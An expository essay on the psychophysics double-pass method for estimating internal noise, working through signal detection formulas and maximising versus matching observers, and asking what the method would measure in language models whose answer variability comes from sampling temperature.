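# Estimating internal noise in language models with double-pass consistency and sampling temperature

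## Repeated trials, noisy observers and sampled answers

The double-pass method comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how people judge lights, sounds and other physical stimuli. An experimenter presents the same set of trials twice, without telling the observer, and counts how often the two answers match. The experimenter then uses that count and the proportion of correct answers to estimate internal noise, the random variation inside an observer that leads the same person to answer the same question differently. Language models also give different answers to the same question, but they do so because software draws each answer at random from probabilities that the network has computed. It is therefore unclear what the method would measure in a language model.

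In a typical trial from Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, a screen shows two patches of random speckle for half a second each, with a one-second gap between them. One patch contains a faint white disc and the other a faint black disc, and the observer presses a key to report their order. Suppose an observer reports "white first", then reports "black first" when exactly the same patches are shown again. Because every pixel was the same, something in the observer must have differed. The changed answer alone doesn't show what differed. The visual system may have registered the discs slightly differently the second time, or it may have registered the same weak evidence both times and the observer guessed differently.

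### Noise and strategy in a human observer

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, reduces a trial to a single number on which the observer bases the choice. This is the decision variable, and in the version that Murray and colleagues use it has two parts:

$$D = E + I$$

$E$ is what the stimulus contributes. If "white first" is signal A and "black first" is signal B, $E$ averages zero on A trials and $\mu_E$ on B trials. It varies around those averages with standard deviation $\sigma_E$ because every trial has its own speckle. This variation is external noise, and repeating a trial reproduces it exactly. $I$ is internal noise, which has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_I$ and takes a new value on every presentation. The noise ratio is $\rho = \sigma_I/\sigma_E$.

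For example, let $\mu_E = 2$ and $\sigma_E = 1$, and let the observer answer B whenever $D$ exceeds 1, the midpoint. On one trial $E$ is 1.2. On the first pass $I$ is +0.5, so $D$ is 1.7 and the observer answers B. On the second pass $E$ is still 1.2 but $I$ is −0.6, so $D$ is 0.6 and the observer, using the same rule, answers A.

Vision scientists study internal noise for its own sake. Vilidaite and Baker (2017), in *Individual differences in internal noise are consistent across two measurement techniques*, trace it to the variability of sensory neurons and cite reports that it differs with age and in conditions such as amblyopia and autism. They also explain that it is awkward to measure because sensitivity, uncertainty and efficiency also affect performance, so a useful method has to separate noise from these factors.

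The decision strategy is the rule that turns the evidence into an answer. Suppose that, given the value of $D$, the observer judges A to be correct with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. A maximising observer answers A every time this $D$ comes up. An observer who follows posterior probability matching answers A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. If the judged probabilities are accurate, the maximiser is right 70% of the time and the matcher only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). By the same sum, the matcher gives the same answer twice with probability 58%, even with no internal noise.

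Uncertainty and inconsistency are easy to confuse. A maximiser who puts A at 51% and B at 49% is about as uncertain as an observer can be, yet without internal noise will answer A on every repetition. Murray and colleagues make the general point that a maximiser can be unsure and highly consistent, whereas an observer who matches accurate probabilities must become inconsistent as those probabilities approach one half.

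Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a noisy observer from one with a poor decision rule. With $\mu_E = 2$ and $\sigma_E = 1$ as before, suppose one observer places the dividing line correctly at 1 but has as much internal noise as external noise ($\rho = 1$). Its accuracy is 76% by the standard formula $P_C = \Phi(d'_D/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d'_D$ is $\mu_E$ divided by the total standard deviation of $D$. A second observer has no internal noise but is biased against B, answering B only when $D$ exceeds 1.87, and it also scores 76%. On a second pass through the same trials, the first observer repeats about three-quarters of its answers and the second repeats all of them.

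The reluctant observer is easy to identify because nearly all of its errors fall on B trials, which would reveal the misplaced line without any repeated trials. A matcher is harder to distinguish from a noisy maximiser, because both make errors evenly on A and B and both change their answers when a trial is repeated. Agreement, the proportion of repeated trials that receive the same answer ($P_A$), is therefore informative about internal noise only if we assume something about the observer's strategy.

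### How a language model answers

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one: Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, give the example of "picture", which is a single token, and "picnic", which is two, "pic" and "nic". The dictionary of Llama 3, a model from Meta, holds 128 thousand of them. Training fixes the network's weights, and use does not alter them. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token in the dictionary, called a logit, and a formula known as the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

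$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a positive number that divides all the logits before their conversion to probabilities. A decoder, ordinary software outside the network, then samples a token, which means picking one at random according to these probabilities.

Imagine a prompt that shows two rows of dashes, asks which is longer and requires a one-letter answer, A or B. Let the logit for A be 3.20 and the logit for B 2.35, and let every other token score so low that it can be ignored. Only the difference matters now. Writing $\Delta$ for this logit gap, here 0.85, the formula reduces to

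$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this gives A a probability of 70%. The following values for the same prompt at other temperatures are calculated from the invented logits, not measured in an experiment.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Chance that two independent answers match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 74% |
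| 0.2 | 99% | 97% |
| towards 0 | 100% | 100% |

The network computes the same two logits in every row, and A's is higher. Temperature changes only how often the decoder picks the other answer.

The formula is undefined at $T = 0$ because it would divide by zero, but as $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. Greedy decoding applies this limit by always choosing that token. It therefore picks A every time whether the logit gap is 0.85 or 0.01, much as the maximiser does at 51%.

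Conde and colleagues note that many commercial models still give slightly different outputs at a temperature of zero, possibly because of how providers divide the work across processors, though the results of two such queries are usually highly correlated. This residual randomness is the closest thing in a language model to noise that nobody deliberately added.

Some interfaces let the experimenter see the probabilities as well as the sampled answer. OpenAI's developer reference describes an option that returns the log probability of each output token, and it can also return values for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The difference between two log probabilities equals the logit gap, because the sum in the denominator of the softmax is common to both. In the example, the log probabilities are −0.356 for A and −1.206 for B, which gives a gap of 0.85 again. (This assumes that the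 interface reports probabilities at a temperature of 1. Otherwise the difference is $\Delta/T$.) Psychophysicists have no comparable measurement for a person. To provide one, the observer with the speckled patches would have to report the judged probability along with the key press.

### Where the randomness enters

A person's internal noise mixes with the evidence before the decision. The experimenter cannot set it to zero, even by instructing the observer, or measure it directly, and so must infer its size from behaviour. It may shrink with practice. Murray and colleagues found higher noise ratios in 22 inexperienced observers than in three practised ones, and attributed the difference mostly to experience and time on the task.

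A language model that answers with one token reverses this order. The network first computes the logits, and the decoder then samples a token from them. The temperature and the logit gap exactly determine how random this draw is. Apart from residual randomness, presenting the same prompt again gives the same logits and a new random draw. An experimenter can reduce the variation by lowering the temperature. In longer answers, however, the network computes each new token's logits from text that includes the tokens already sampled, so an early random draw can change the later logits.

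An experimenter's control over temperature depends on the vendor, and is more limited than it was a few years ago. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, warns that support for parameters differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's user forum, a developer who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano quotes an error message saying that the model accepted only the default value, 1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that version 1.0 of the company's Python software, released on 20 August 2026, removed temperature and two other sampling controls from its methods for sending messages. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors' models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer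 supports these settings and that they will be ignored if a request includes them. An experimenter could therefore ask for greedy decoding, receive sampled answers and mistake the variation for a property of the model.

Access to token probabilities is also inconsistent. Users in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, report errors when they request them from GPT-5.2, and say that the GPT-5.4 series returns the value for the sampled token but an empty list of alternatives. If only two answers are possible, that value is enough, because the two probabilities sum to one. Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties because anyone with the hardware can download the weights, run the network and choose the decoder. So the claim that the experimenter sets the noise holds fully for open-weight models, but it needs to be checked for each commercial model.

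### What an observer model can recover

These details matter more now that researchers have begun to treat language models as experimental subjects, rather than only asking them for their best answers. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, fitted observer models from human psychophysics, with a term for response noise, to nine language models at a fixed temperature of 0.7. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fits a single behavioural model to both people and language models, using parameters with names such as "strategy memory", "choice bias" and "choice inertia". The fit is good by the usual standard, since in all 38 cases the behavioural model predicts held-out choices better than a baseline built from each agent's own choice frequencies.

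A good fit of this kind shows that an equation describes the answers, but not how much of each fitted value comes from the network and how much from the decoder. The 2026 model passes a weighted sum of influences through a logistic curve to get the probability of a choice, which is the same form as the two-token softmax above. If a language model's logit gap were such a weighted sum, halving the temperature would double every fitted weight. An analyst who did not know the temperature could then report a more decisive strategy even though the network's computation had not changed.

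Repeating identical trials seems the natural check, since psychophysicists do this with people, but no published study appears to have carried out a full double-pass noise estimate on a language model. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which tests how faint a pattern such models can detect, reports a "consistency" score, but this is the average agreement between answers to 25 different phrasings of the question. Changing the phrasing changes the stimulus, so low consistency (found in the Intern2.5 family of models, and much less so in Llava1.5-7B) reflects sensitivity to wording as well as any randomness in the decoder. For now, the results the double-pass method would give for a language model have to be derived from the equations for human observers and the softmax.

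A language model answers a fixed set of two-choice trials twice at temperature $T$, with accuracy $P_C$ and agreement $P_A$. For a person, the double-pass method converts these two proportions into an estimate of $\rho$, and how that estimate changes with accuracy is evidence about whether the person maximises or matches. For the model, the logit gap $\Delta$ on each trial and the temperature already fix the probability of every answer, apart from residual randomness. If an experimenter knows $\Delta$ and $T$, do $P_C$ and $P_A$ provide any further evidence about the model's decision strategy? If $\Delta$ or $T$ is hidden, which conclusions about strategy do the two proportions still support?

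## Internal noise and the double-pass estimate

For a human observer, accuracy and agreement are enough to calculate the noise ratio $\rho$ if the observer behaves as signal detection theory assumes. The method measures internal noise only relative to external noise because the decision variable has no unit of its own, as Neri (2018) points out in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*. The ratio can therefore change while the observer stays the same. For example, $\rho$ halves if the experimenter doubles the external noise and the internal fluctuations stay the same size.

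### From two proportions to a noise ratio

The algebra is simplest when the standard deviation of the external noise is the unit and positive values always favour the correct answer. On each trial, the stimulus then contributes $E \sim N(m, 1)$ and internal noise adds $I \sim N(0, \rho^2)$, where $m$ is how strongly an average trial favours the correct answer. If the observer's dividing line is at the midpoint, $m = \mu_E/2\sigma_E$, so $\mu_E = 2$ and $\sigma_E = 1$ give $m = 1$.

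The observer answers correctly when $E + I$ is above zero. This sum has mean $m$ and variance $1 + \rho^2$, so accuracy is

$$P_C = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}\right)$$

For agreement, hold the stimulus fixed at some value $e$. The chance of a correct answer is then $\Phi(e/\rho)$, and because internal noise takes a new value on the second pass, the chance of two correct answers is the square of that. The chance of two wrong answers is the square of the remainder. Averaging over all the values that the stimulus can take gives

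$$P_A = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{e}{\rho}\right)^2 + \left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{e}{\rho}\right)\right)^2\right]\phi(e-m)\,de$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With $\rho = 1$, a trial on which $e = 0.2$ produces matching answers only 51% of the time, and a trial on which $e = 2$ produces them 96% of the time. Nearly all the agreement above chance therefore comes from trials with strong evidence, whether that evidence points to the right answer or the wrong one.

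These are two equations in two unknowns, and the experimenter has measured both left-hand sides. Murray and colleagues solve them by computer, searching for the sensitivity and noise ratio whose predicted proportions lie closest to the measured ones, with closeness given by the sum of the two squared errors. The logic is easier to follow through the correlation between the passes. The decision variables on the two passes share $E$ but not $I$, so their covariance is 1, each has variance $1 + \rho^2$, and their correlation is

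$$r = \frac{1}{1+\rho^2}$$

Suppose an observer scores $P_C = 76.0\%$ and $P_A = 74.7\%$. The accuracy formula gives $m/\sqrt{1+\rho^2} = 0.707$. The two answers differ on 25.3% of trials, and exactly one is correct each time, so the proportion of trials with two correct answers is 76.0% minus half of 25.3%, or about 63.4%. This figure would be 57.8% (76.0% squared) for unrelated passes and 76.0% for identical ones. Under the normal model, 63.4% requires a correlation of $r = 0.5$. Then $\rho = \sqrt{1/r - 1} = 1$, and $m = 0.707 \times \sqrt{2} = 1$.

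The value of $m$ also tells the experimenter how much the noise costs. Without internal noise, this observer's accuracy would be $\Phi(1)$, or 84%.

### An observer at chance

When $m = 0$ the stimulus favours neither answer on average, accuracy is 50%, and the integral has an exact solution. Imagine an arrow in a plane that is equally likely to point in any direction, and two fixed axes separated by an angle $\theta$. The decision variables on the two passes behave like the arrow's projections onto the two axes, with $r = \cos\theta$. Their signs differ when the arrow points to the positive side of one axis and the negative side of the other, which happens with probability $\theta/\pi$. Agreement is therefore $1 - \arccos(r)/\pi$, or equivalently

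$$P_A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\rho^2}\right)$$

The table gives values calculated from this formula, alongside values from the full integral for an observer who is right 76% of the time.

| Noise ratio $\rho$ | Agreement at 50% accuracy | Agreement at 76% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 79.5% | 84.2% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 74.7% |
| 2 | 56.4% | 67.6% |
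| 4 | 51.9% | 64.7% |
| towards infinity | 50% | 63.5% |

The bottom row shows the lowest agreement expected at each accuracy. When internal noise is much larger than the stimulus variation, the two passes become independent and agreement falls to $P_C^2 + (1-P_C)^2$. Agreement therefore means little unless accuracy is also known. For example, agreement of 67% implies a ratio of 1 for an observer at chance but a ratio above 2 for one who is right 76% of the time.

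### Why large ratios are hard to measure

For the observer at chance, every ratio from 2 to infinity has to fit within the last 6.4 percentage points of agreement. Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which agreement falls as noise rises:

$$\left|\frac{dP_A}{d\rho}\right| = \frac{2}{\pi(1+\rho^2)\sqrt{2+\rho^2}}$$

Raising $\rho$ by 0.1 lowers agreement by 1.8 points when $\rho$ is 1, by half a point when $\rho$ is 2, and by less than a tenth of a point when $\rho$ is 4. With 500 repeated pairs, the sampling error in measured agreement is about 2 points in all three cases. Dividing that error by the rate at which agreement falls as $\rho$ rises gives a standard error in the estimate of $\rho$ of about 0.11 when the true value is 1, 0.43 when it is 2, and 2.5 when it is 4.

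The error is also lopsided. If the true ratio is 2, measured agreement that is one standard error too high gives an estimate of 1.7, and agreement that is one standard error too low gives 2.6. If the true ratio is 4, measured agreement would fall below 50% about one time in five, and no noise ratio fits agreement that low.

Researchers deal with this by discarding estimates. Murray and colleagues had at least 100 repeated pairs at each signal strength for their practised observers, and computed a confidence interval for each ratio by resampling the counts 10,000 times. They dropped any estimate whose upper limit was more than twice the estimate, as well as one inexperienced observer whose answers implied a nearly infinite ratio. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, treats values above 5 as failures of estimation, and found the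 remaining individual estimates too variable to build into models of each observer. Such rules are sensible for single estimates, but they remove high values more often than low ones, so an average of the remaining estimates will tend to understate the noise in any group that includes very inconsistent people.

### Typical values in people

The method began in hearing research, where Vilidaite and Baker cite a 1964 study by Green as an early use. The calculation that turns the two proportions into a noise ratio comes from a 1988 study of visual detection by Burgess and Colborne. The two later values most often quoted for people differ by almost a factor of two. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* (Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri, 2012) reports that Burgess and Colborne obtained a ratio of 0.75, whereas Neri's 2010 survey of many perceptual tasks found an average of 1.35 (standard deviation 0.75).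 At 75% accuracy, these ratios correspond to agreement on about 78% and 70% of repeated trials.

Neri attributed the gap to the difficulty of the tasks, because the survey included more complex judgements than the simple detection that Burgess and Colborne studied. When he restricted the analysis to low-level tasks, the average fell to 0.8. The values in the survey also varied widely. They followed a lognormal distribution with a long upper tail, and a ratio of 2 lies within one standard deviation of the mean. There is therefore no single figure for human internal noise to compare a language model with.

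Researchers have used the method to study word recognition as well as the detection of faint lights and tones. In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters and decides whether it is a word (BRAIN) or not (BRANK). Researchers who use this task usually analyse response times and treat the answers as if a person who recognises a word once will always recognise it. Diependaele and colleagues tested that assumption with data from the Dutch Lexicon Project, in which 39 people each judged more than 28,000 strings. Block 50 repeated the 500 strings of block 1. Most participants completed more than 20,000 other trials over several weeks between the two blocks, so they are unlikely to have remembered particular answers.

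The participants gave the same answer to about 83% of the repeated strings, and the typical noise ratio was about 0.6. Agreement was 90% for non-words and 76% for words, with most of the inconsistency on rare words. For words that occur less than once per million, the ratio averaged 1.05. People with higher sensitivity had lower ratios (a correlation of −0.57). When Diependaele and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the lower sensitivity typical of perceptual experiments, the predicted ratio fell within the range found in Neri's survey.

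They conclude that people are about as noisy in judging words as in judging patterns of equal difficulty. This is plausible, but the external noise in this task is the natural variation in how word-like the strings seem, which no experimenter set. A reader who sees more of this variation would have a lower ratio of internal to external noise, even with the same internal noise as other readers.

Diependaele and colleagues see no reason why the number of passes should bias the estimate, and they cite earlier work in which more than two passes gave ratios in the same range. The equations support this view. Any two passes have the same expected agreement, so extra passes add more pairs to average without changing the expected agreement. More passes would also allow a check on the normal model that two passes do not. With ten presentations of each string, an analyst could roughly estimate how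 often the person calls each string a word, then compare the spread of those frequencies across strings with the spread the model predicts.

Hasan, Joosten and Neri estimate the precision of the double-pass method at 10–20%, depending on the number of trials and observers. The calculation for 500 pairs agrees well with that range, giving a standard error of 11% at a ratio of 1 and 21% at a ratio of 2. It does not support that range for noisier observers.

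Clinical researchers still use the method. In a May 2026 conference poster, *Inconsistent orientation discrimination indicates elevated internal noise in schizophrenia*, Reynoso, Freed and colleagues apply it to judgements of orientation.

### Comparison with other measures of noise

If agreement reflects a real property of the observer, other ways of measuring internal noise should rank people similarly. Vilidaite and Baker compared the double-pass method with two alternatives. In the equivalent noise method, the experimenter adds increasing amounts of external noise and finds the level at which performance starts to fall, since weaker external noise should be masked by the observer's own. In pedestal masking, the experimenter measures the smallest increase in contrast the observer can detect from each of several starting levels. A model fitted to these thresholds has one parameter for internal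 noise and another for gain control, the process by which the visual system reduces its response to strong signals.

Seven observers completed all three tasks, judging which of two flickering striped patches had the brighter central bar. The double-pass task had 21 combinations of external noise and target strength, with 100 trials per pass for each combination. Vilidaite and Baker then used the models fitted to the other two tasks to predict accuracy and agreement. The gain control model had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.14 for the linear model behind the equivalent noise method. Both models predicted the results reasonably well when external noise was absent or weak. The condition without external noise is only a modest test, however, because accuracy alone determines the expected agreement there. When external noise was strong, both models predicted more agreement than most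 observers showed.

Vilidaite and Baker suggest that some of the shortfall in agreement has little to do with perception. People press the wrong key, prefer the first or second interval, or avoid the interval they chose on the previous trial. These effects are most visible when strong external noise should make the answers nearly deterministic. Someone with no internal noise who pressed a random key on 10% of trials would show 90.5% agreement, which the formula for an observer at chance converts to a noise ratio of about 0.2.

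In a second study with fewer conditions and more people, Vilidaite and Baker tested 46 observers and excluded six who performed at chance in most or all conditions. Among the remaining 40, agreement correlated at −0.68 with the noise parameter from pedestal masking, so people with more fitted noise tended to be less consistent. Agreement did not correlate significantly with the gain control parameter (−0.14). When they split each person's double-pass data in half, the halves correlated at 0.88.

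These results are good evidence that agreement measures a stable difference between people, and that this difference is correlated with noise measured in another task. They are weaker evidence for the absolute size of any ratio. A correlation of −0.68 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. The pedestal model, like the double-pass model, also adds noise after the other stages of processing, so the two methods could agree on who is noisy and still both be wrong about how the noise enters.

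### Response bias and rating scales

The basic formulas assume that the observer has no preference for either answer. A preference raises agreement without reducing noise, so the formulas can severely underestimate the noise. Suppose an observer ignores the stimulus and answers B at random on 90% of trials. If A and B are equally common, accuracy is 50%, and agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The formula for an unbiased observer at chance gives a noise ratio of 0.43 for these figures. The true ratio is infinite, because the stimulus has no effect on the answers.

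Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, solves this by treating each stimulus and each answer separately. Let $p_s$ be the proportion of B answers to stimulus $s$. The probability of answering B on both passes is then

$$P_{BB|s} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_s)\sqrt{1+\rho^2}-e}{\rho}\right)^2\phi(e)\,de$$

The proportion $p_s$ reflects both the observer's sensitivity and the preference for B, so $\rho$ is the only unknown. For the person who answers B at random, $p_s$ is 0.9 for both stimuli and the proportion of repeated B answers is 0.81, the square of 0.9, so the only ratio that fits is infinity. Diependaele and colleagues used Ahumada's equations because their participants had a small but reliable preference for answering "non-word".

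In laboratory tasks with two equally likely intervals, the correction often makes little difference. Neri checked this in the 2018 study, where the average bias was close to zero. Ratios estimated with and without the correction correlated at about 0.8, and the trends across conditions were the same. He kept the uncorrected estimates because the simpler model gave more stable results.

Another extension uses answers that carry a degree of confidence. Kuuramo, Saarinen and Kurki (2022), in *Forgetting in visual working memory*, asked people to compare a pattern with one they had seen either half a second or four seconds earlier. The observers chose from four responses, running from "definitely similar" to "definitely different". The model places three dividing lines on the decision variable instead of one. If $c_{l-1}$ and $c_l$ are the boundaries of response $l$, the probability of giving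 response $l$ on the first pass and response $k$ on the second, for a fixed stimulus value $e$, is

$$\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c_l-e}{\rho}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c_{l-1}-e}{\rho}\right)\right]\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c_k-e}{\rho}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c_{k-1}-e}{\rho}\right)\right]$$

Averaging over $e$ gives the expected frequency of each of the 16 possible pairs of responses. Ratings carry more information than a two-way choice because a change from "probably similar" to "probably different" takes a smaller fluctuation than a change from "definitely similar" to "definitely different".

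The average noise ratio rose from 1.30 after half a second to 2.21 after four seconds in nine observers who compared striped patterns, and from 0.94 to 1.72 in nine others who compared outlines of shapes. The groups were small and each increase was only just statistically significant, but the estimates also predicted a separate feature of the data, the slope of each observer's curve relating hits to false alarms. Kuuramo and colleagues converted the noise estimates into predicted slopes, which correlated at 0.56 with the observed slopes.

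All these ratios come from trials on which the two patterns differed substantially. On the "similar" trials the external noise was only a tenth as large, and Kuuramo and colleagues could not obtain a reliable ratio. The precision formula explains why. If internal noise is the same size on both kinds of trial, a ratio of 1.3 on the "different" trials becomes at least 13 on the "similar" ones, where agreement barely depends on $\rho$. The method therefore works only if the stimuli vary enough.

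Response times allow a more direct calculation, since they are already numbers on a scale. Diependaele and colleagues assumed that each response time is the sum of a part due to the string and a part due to the person. The correlation between the two runs then equals $r$, so $\rho = \sqrt{1/r-1}$ can be calculated without an integral. This gave a $\rho$ of about 1.8, three times the ratio for the answers.

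### Limits on predicting the observer

Agreement also limits how well any model can predict an observer's individual answers, and this result holds without assuming normal distributions or decision variables. Suppose that on a given trial the observer would answer A with probability $q$. The best model always predicts the more likely answer. Let $u = |2q - 1|$, which is 0 when both answers are equally likely and 1 when the answer is certain. Then the answers match across two passes with probability $(1+u^2)/2$, and the best model is right with probability $(1+u)/2$.

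Over all trials, measured agreement $x$ therefore fixes the average of $u^2$ at $2x - 1$. It does not fix the average of $u$, which is what the best model's success depends on. Because $u$ lies between 0 and 1, its average cannot be lower than the average of its square. Nor can it be higher than the square root of that average. The best model's success rate must then satisfy

$$x \;\leq\; \text{best achievable prediction} \;\leq\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2x-1}}{2}$$

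The lower limit applies when the observer is certain on some trials and guesses at random on the others, and the upper limit applies when it is equally unsure on every trial. The normal model falls between them. At chance accuracy with $\rho = 1$, agreement is 66.7%, the limits are 66.7% and 78.9%, and a model given $E$ on every trial would predict 75% of the answers.

For the lexical decision data, agreement of 83% gives limits of 83% and 91%, so even a perfect account of how these people recognise words would mispredict at least 9% of their answers. The limits fall close to 50% for the rarest words. Diependaele and colleagues take this as a sign that people are often guessing when they answer "word" to these items.

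A model whose success rate is below $x$ has room for improvement, but reaching the range does not show that the model is correct. In the 2015 study, Neri compared human answers with those of a template matcher, a model that compares each image with a stored pattern and chooses the better match. Its success rate fell within the range. A model with gain control predicted answers trial by trial about as well, but only the gain control model could also account for how observers weighted the image across four kinds of visual noise.

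### What the estimate assumes

Everything except the limits on prediction assumes that the observer reduces each trial to one number or, in a two-interval task, reduces each interval to one number and chooses the larger. Neri stresses that the method makes no assumption about how the brain computes that number, so it applies to nonlinear systems as well as linear ones.

The estimate also requires internal noise to act late, as a quantity added just before the choice. Neri accepts that real noise has many sources, but assumes that their combined effect is so similar to that of one late, additive source that experiments can't distinguish the two. Early noise is harder to handle because later stages transform it along with the stimulus. *Estimating the contribution of early and late noise* (2020) notes that the result typically has no exact formula and requires extensive simulation.

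Some evidence supports the simpler picture. Neri's 2015 study compared noise that varied across the whole image with noise that varied only from left to right. An early noise source might produce different ratios for the two, but the ratios did not differ. They were also unrelated to sensitivity, as expected if the noise source is additive. However, the ratios in the lexical decision data were related to sensitivity, and Neri's 2018 study found more internal noise at low contrast. A single ratio should therefore describe one observer in one condition, and applying it to another condition requires a further assumption.

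Even when the late-noise model fits, the fit does not show whether the evidence or the observer's dividing line fluctuates. Ahumada attaches the noise to the dividing line and points out that attaching it to the evidence would make no difference. A person with wavering perception and a fixed dividing line can have the same accuracy and agreement as a person with steady perception and a wavering dividing line.

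The estimates depend little on the assumption of a normal distribution. When Neri tried alternatives, including the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimates changed by less than a realistic experiment could detect.

Independence between passes matters more. If the observer remembers earlier answers, or a slow drift affects both passes alike, the internal noise on the two passes will have some correlation $c$. The correlation between the decision variables then rises to $(1+c\rho^2)/(1+\rho^2)$, and the method returns

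$$\tilde\rho = \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{1+c\rho^2}}$$

The apparent noise ratio, $\tilde\rho$, is the value that the method gives whether or not the observer satisfies its assumptions. With a true ratio of 1 and $c = 0.3$, $\tilde\rho$ is 0.73. The shared part of the internal noise is the same on both passes, like the stimulus, so the calculation attributes it to the stimulus.

Finally, the observer must follow a fixed maximising rule and always answer according to the sign of $E + I$. In the equations, $I$ is the only source of inconsistency, so if an observer draws some answers at random, as in posterior probability matching, the method will count that randomness as internal noise too.

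## Telling noise from decision strategy in human observers

A decision strategy includes the weight an observer gives to each piece of evidence, the position of the dividing line and any randomness in the final choice. An observer can make errors because internal noise disturbs a good rule, because the rule is fixed but wrong, or because the rule is itself random. A fixed but wrong rule without internal noise is easy to identify with a second pass, because the observer repeats every answer. The other two cases are harder to tell apart because they can produce similar rates of repetition. At 76% accuracy, a maximiser with equal internal and external noise repeats 74.7% of its answers, and an observer who uses posterior probability matching with no internal noise repeats 76%.

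These two observers differ by 1.3 percentage points, less than the sampling error from 500 repeated pairs. Murray and colleagues separated them by looking at how agreement changes as the task gets harder.

### Maximising and matching near chance

Their two model observers receive the same decision variable and differ only in the last step. Each takes a value $d$ and works out how likely that value would be on A trials and on B trials. Because the two signals are equally common, the probability that A is correct is

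$$P(A\mid d)=\frac{f(d\mid A)}{f(d\mid A)+f(d\mid B)}$$

where $f$ is the normal density of $D$ on each kind of trial. Matching appeals to some modellers because it explains why people's answers vary at all, and does so without an adjustable parameter.

In the earlier example with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the matcher was right 58% of the time and repeated 58% of its answers. The two figures are equal whenever the probability $p$ is accurate, because both are $p^2+(1-p)^2$. A matcher with no internal noise therefore has $P_A = P_C$ when averaged over all trials.

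As this matcher's accuracy approaches 50%, its agreement must too. Internal noise lowers the matcher's agreement below its accuracy, because the noise changes $d$ between passes while the correct answer stays the same. Agreement therefore cannot exceed accuracy for any matcher whose probabilities are accurate.

The table compares a matcher that has no internal noise with a maximiser whose noise ratio is 1. The last column converts the matcher's results into an apparent noise ratio. All values are calculated from the normal model.

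| Accuracy | Agreement, maximiser with $\rho = 1$ | Agreement, matcher | Apparent noise ratio, matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 75% | 74% | 75% | 0.9 |
| 70% | 71% | 70% | 1.1 |
| 65% | 69% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 68% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 55% | 67% | 55% | 2.4 |

The ratio rises because the randomness of matching does not shrink with the signal. The evidence can be expressed as log odds, the logarithm of $P(A\mid d)/P(B\mid d)$, which is zero when both answers are equally likely. Choosing A with probability $P(A\mid d)$ is equivalent to adding a random number from a logistic distribution to the log odds and choosing A if the total is positive. That random number always has a standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, or 1.81. A noiseless observer's log odds have a standard deviation of $d'_D$ across trials of one kind, and this falls as the signal gets fainter. The matcher therefore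 resembles a maximiser with a noise ratio of about $1.81/d'_D$. This approximation gives 0.95 at 75% accuracy and 1.8 at 60%, close to the exact values.

### Practised observers

Experiment 1 tested the prediction with three graduate students from vision laboratories, who judged the order of the faint white and black discs. Each completed 33 blocks of 300 trials, and in every block trials 151 to 200 repeated trials 101 to 150. The discs' contrast rose after an error and fell after two correct answers. This held overall accuracy near 71% and produced enough trials at several contrasts to compare easier and harder ones.

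As accuracy rises from 58% to 75%, the apparent noise ratio of a noiseless matcher falls from 1.89 to 0.93. This is a slope of −5.6, or a drop of 0.56 for every 10-point rise in accuracy. The fitted slopes for the three observers were −0.37, 0.28 and −0.46. The lower limits of their 95% confidence intervals were −2.85, −1.97 and −4.24, so all three intervals excluded −5.6.

The intervals are wide enough to allow a real increase, at about three-quarters of the predicted slope for one observer. The size of the ratios is better evidence against the matching account. At low accuracy, the observers' ratios were below the lowest value a matcher can have, so their agreement was higher than their accuracy. Extra internal noise can't explain this, because it would only lower agreement.

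Murray and colleagues found the same result in older data. In Burgess and Colborne's experiments on detecting striped patterns, the ratios at the lowest accuracy were far below the matcher's minimum. Gold, Bennett and Sekuler asked observers to identify one of ten patterns and found a roughly constant ratio from just above 10% correct, which is chance in that task, to almost 100%.

Another argument, based on efficiency, does not require repeated trials. Efficiency is the square of an observer's sensitivity $d'$ divided by the square of the highest $d'$ the stimulus allows. Even a matcher that has no internal noise and uses the image perfectly loses much of the evidence in its final random choice. Its efficiency is about 50% when it scores 75% correct and only 26% when it scores 60%. With the same evidence that the matcher has when it scores 60%, a maximiser would score 69%.

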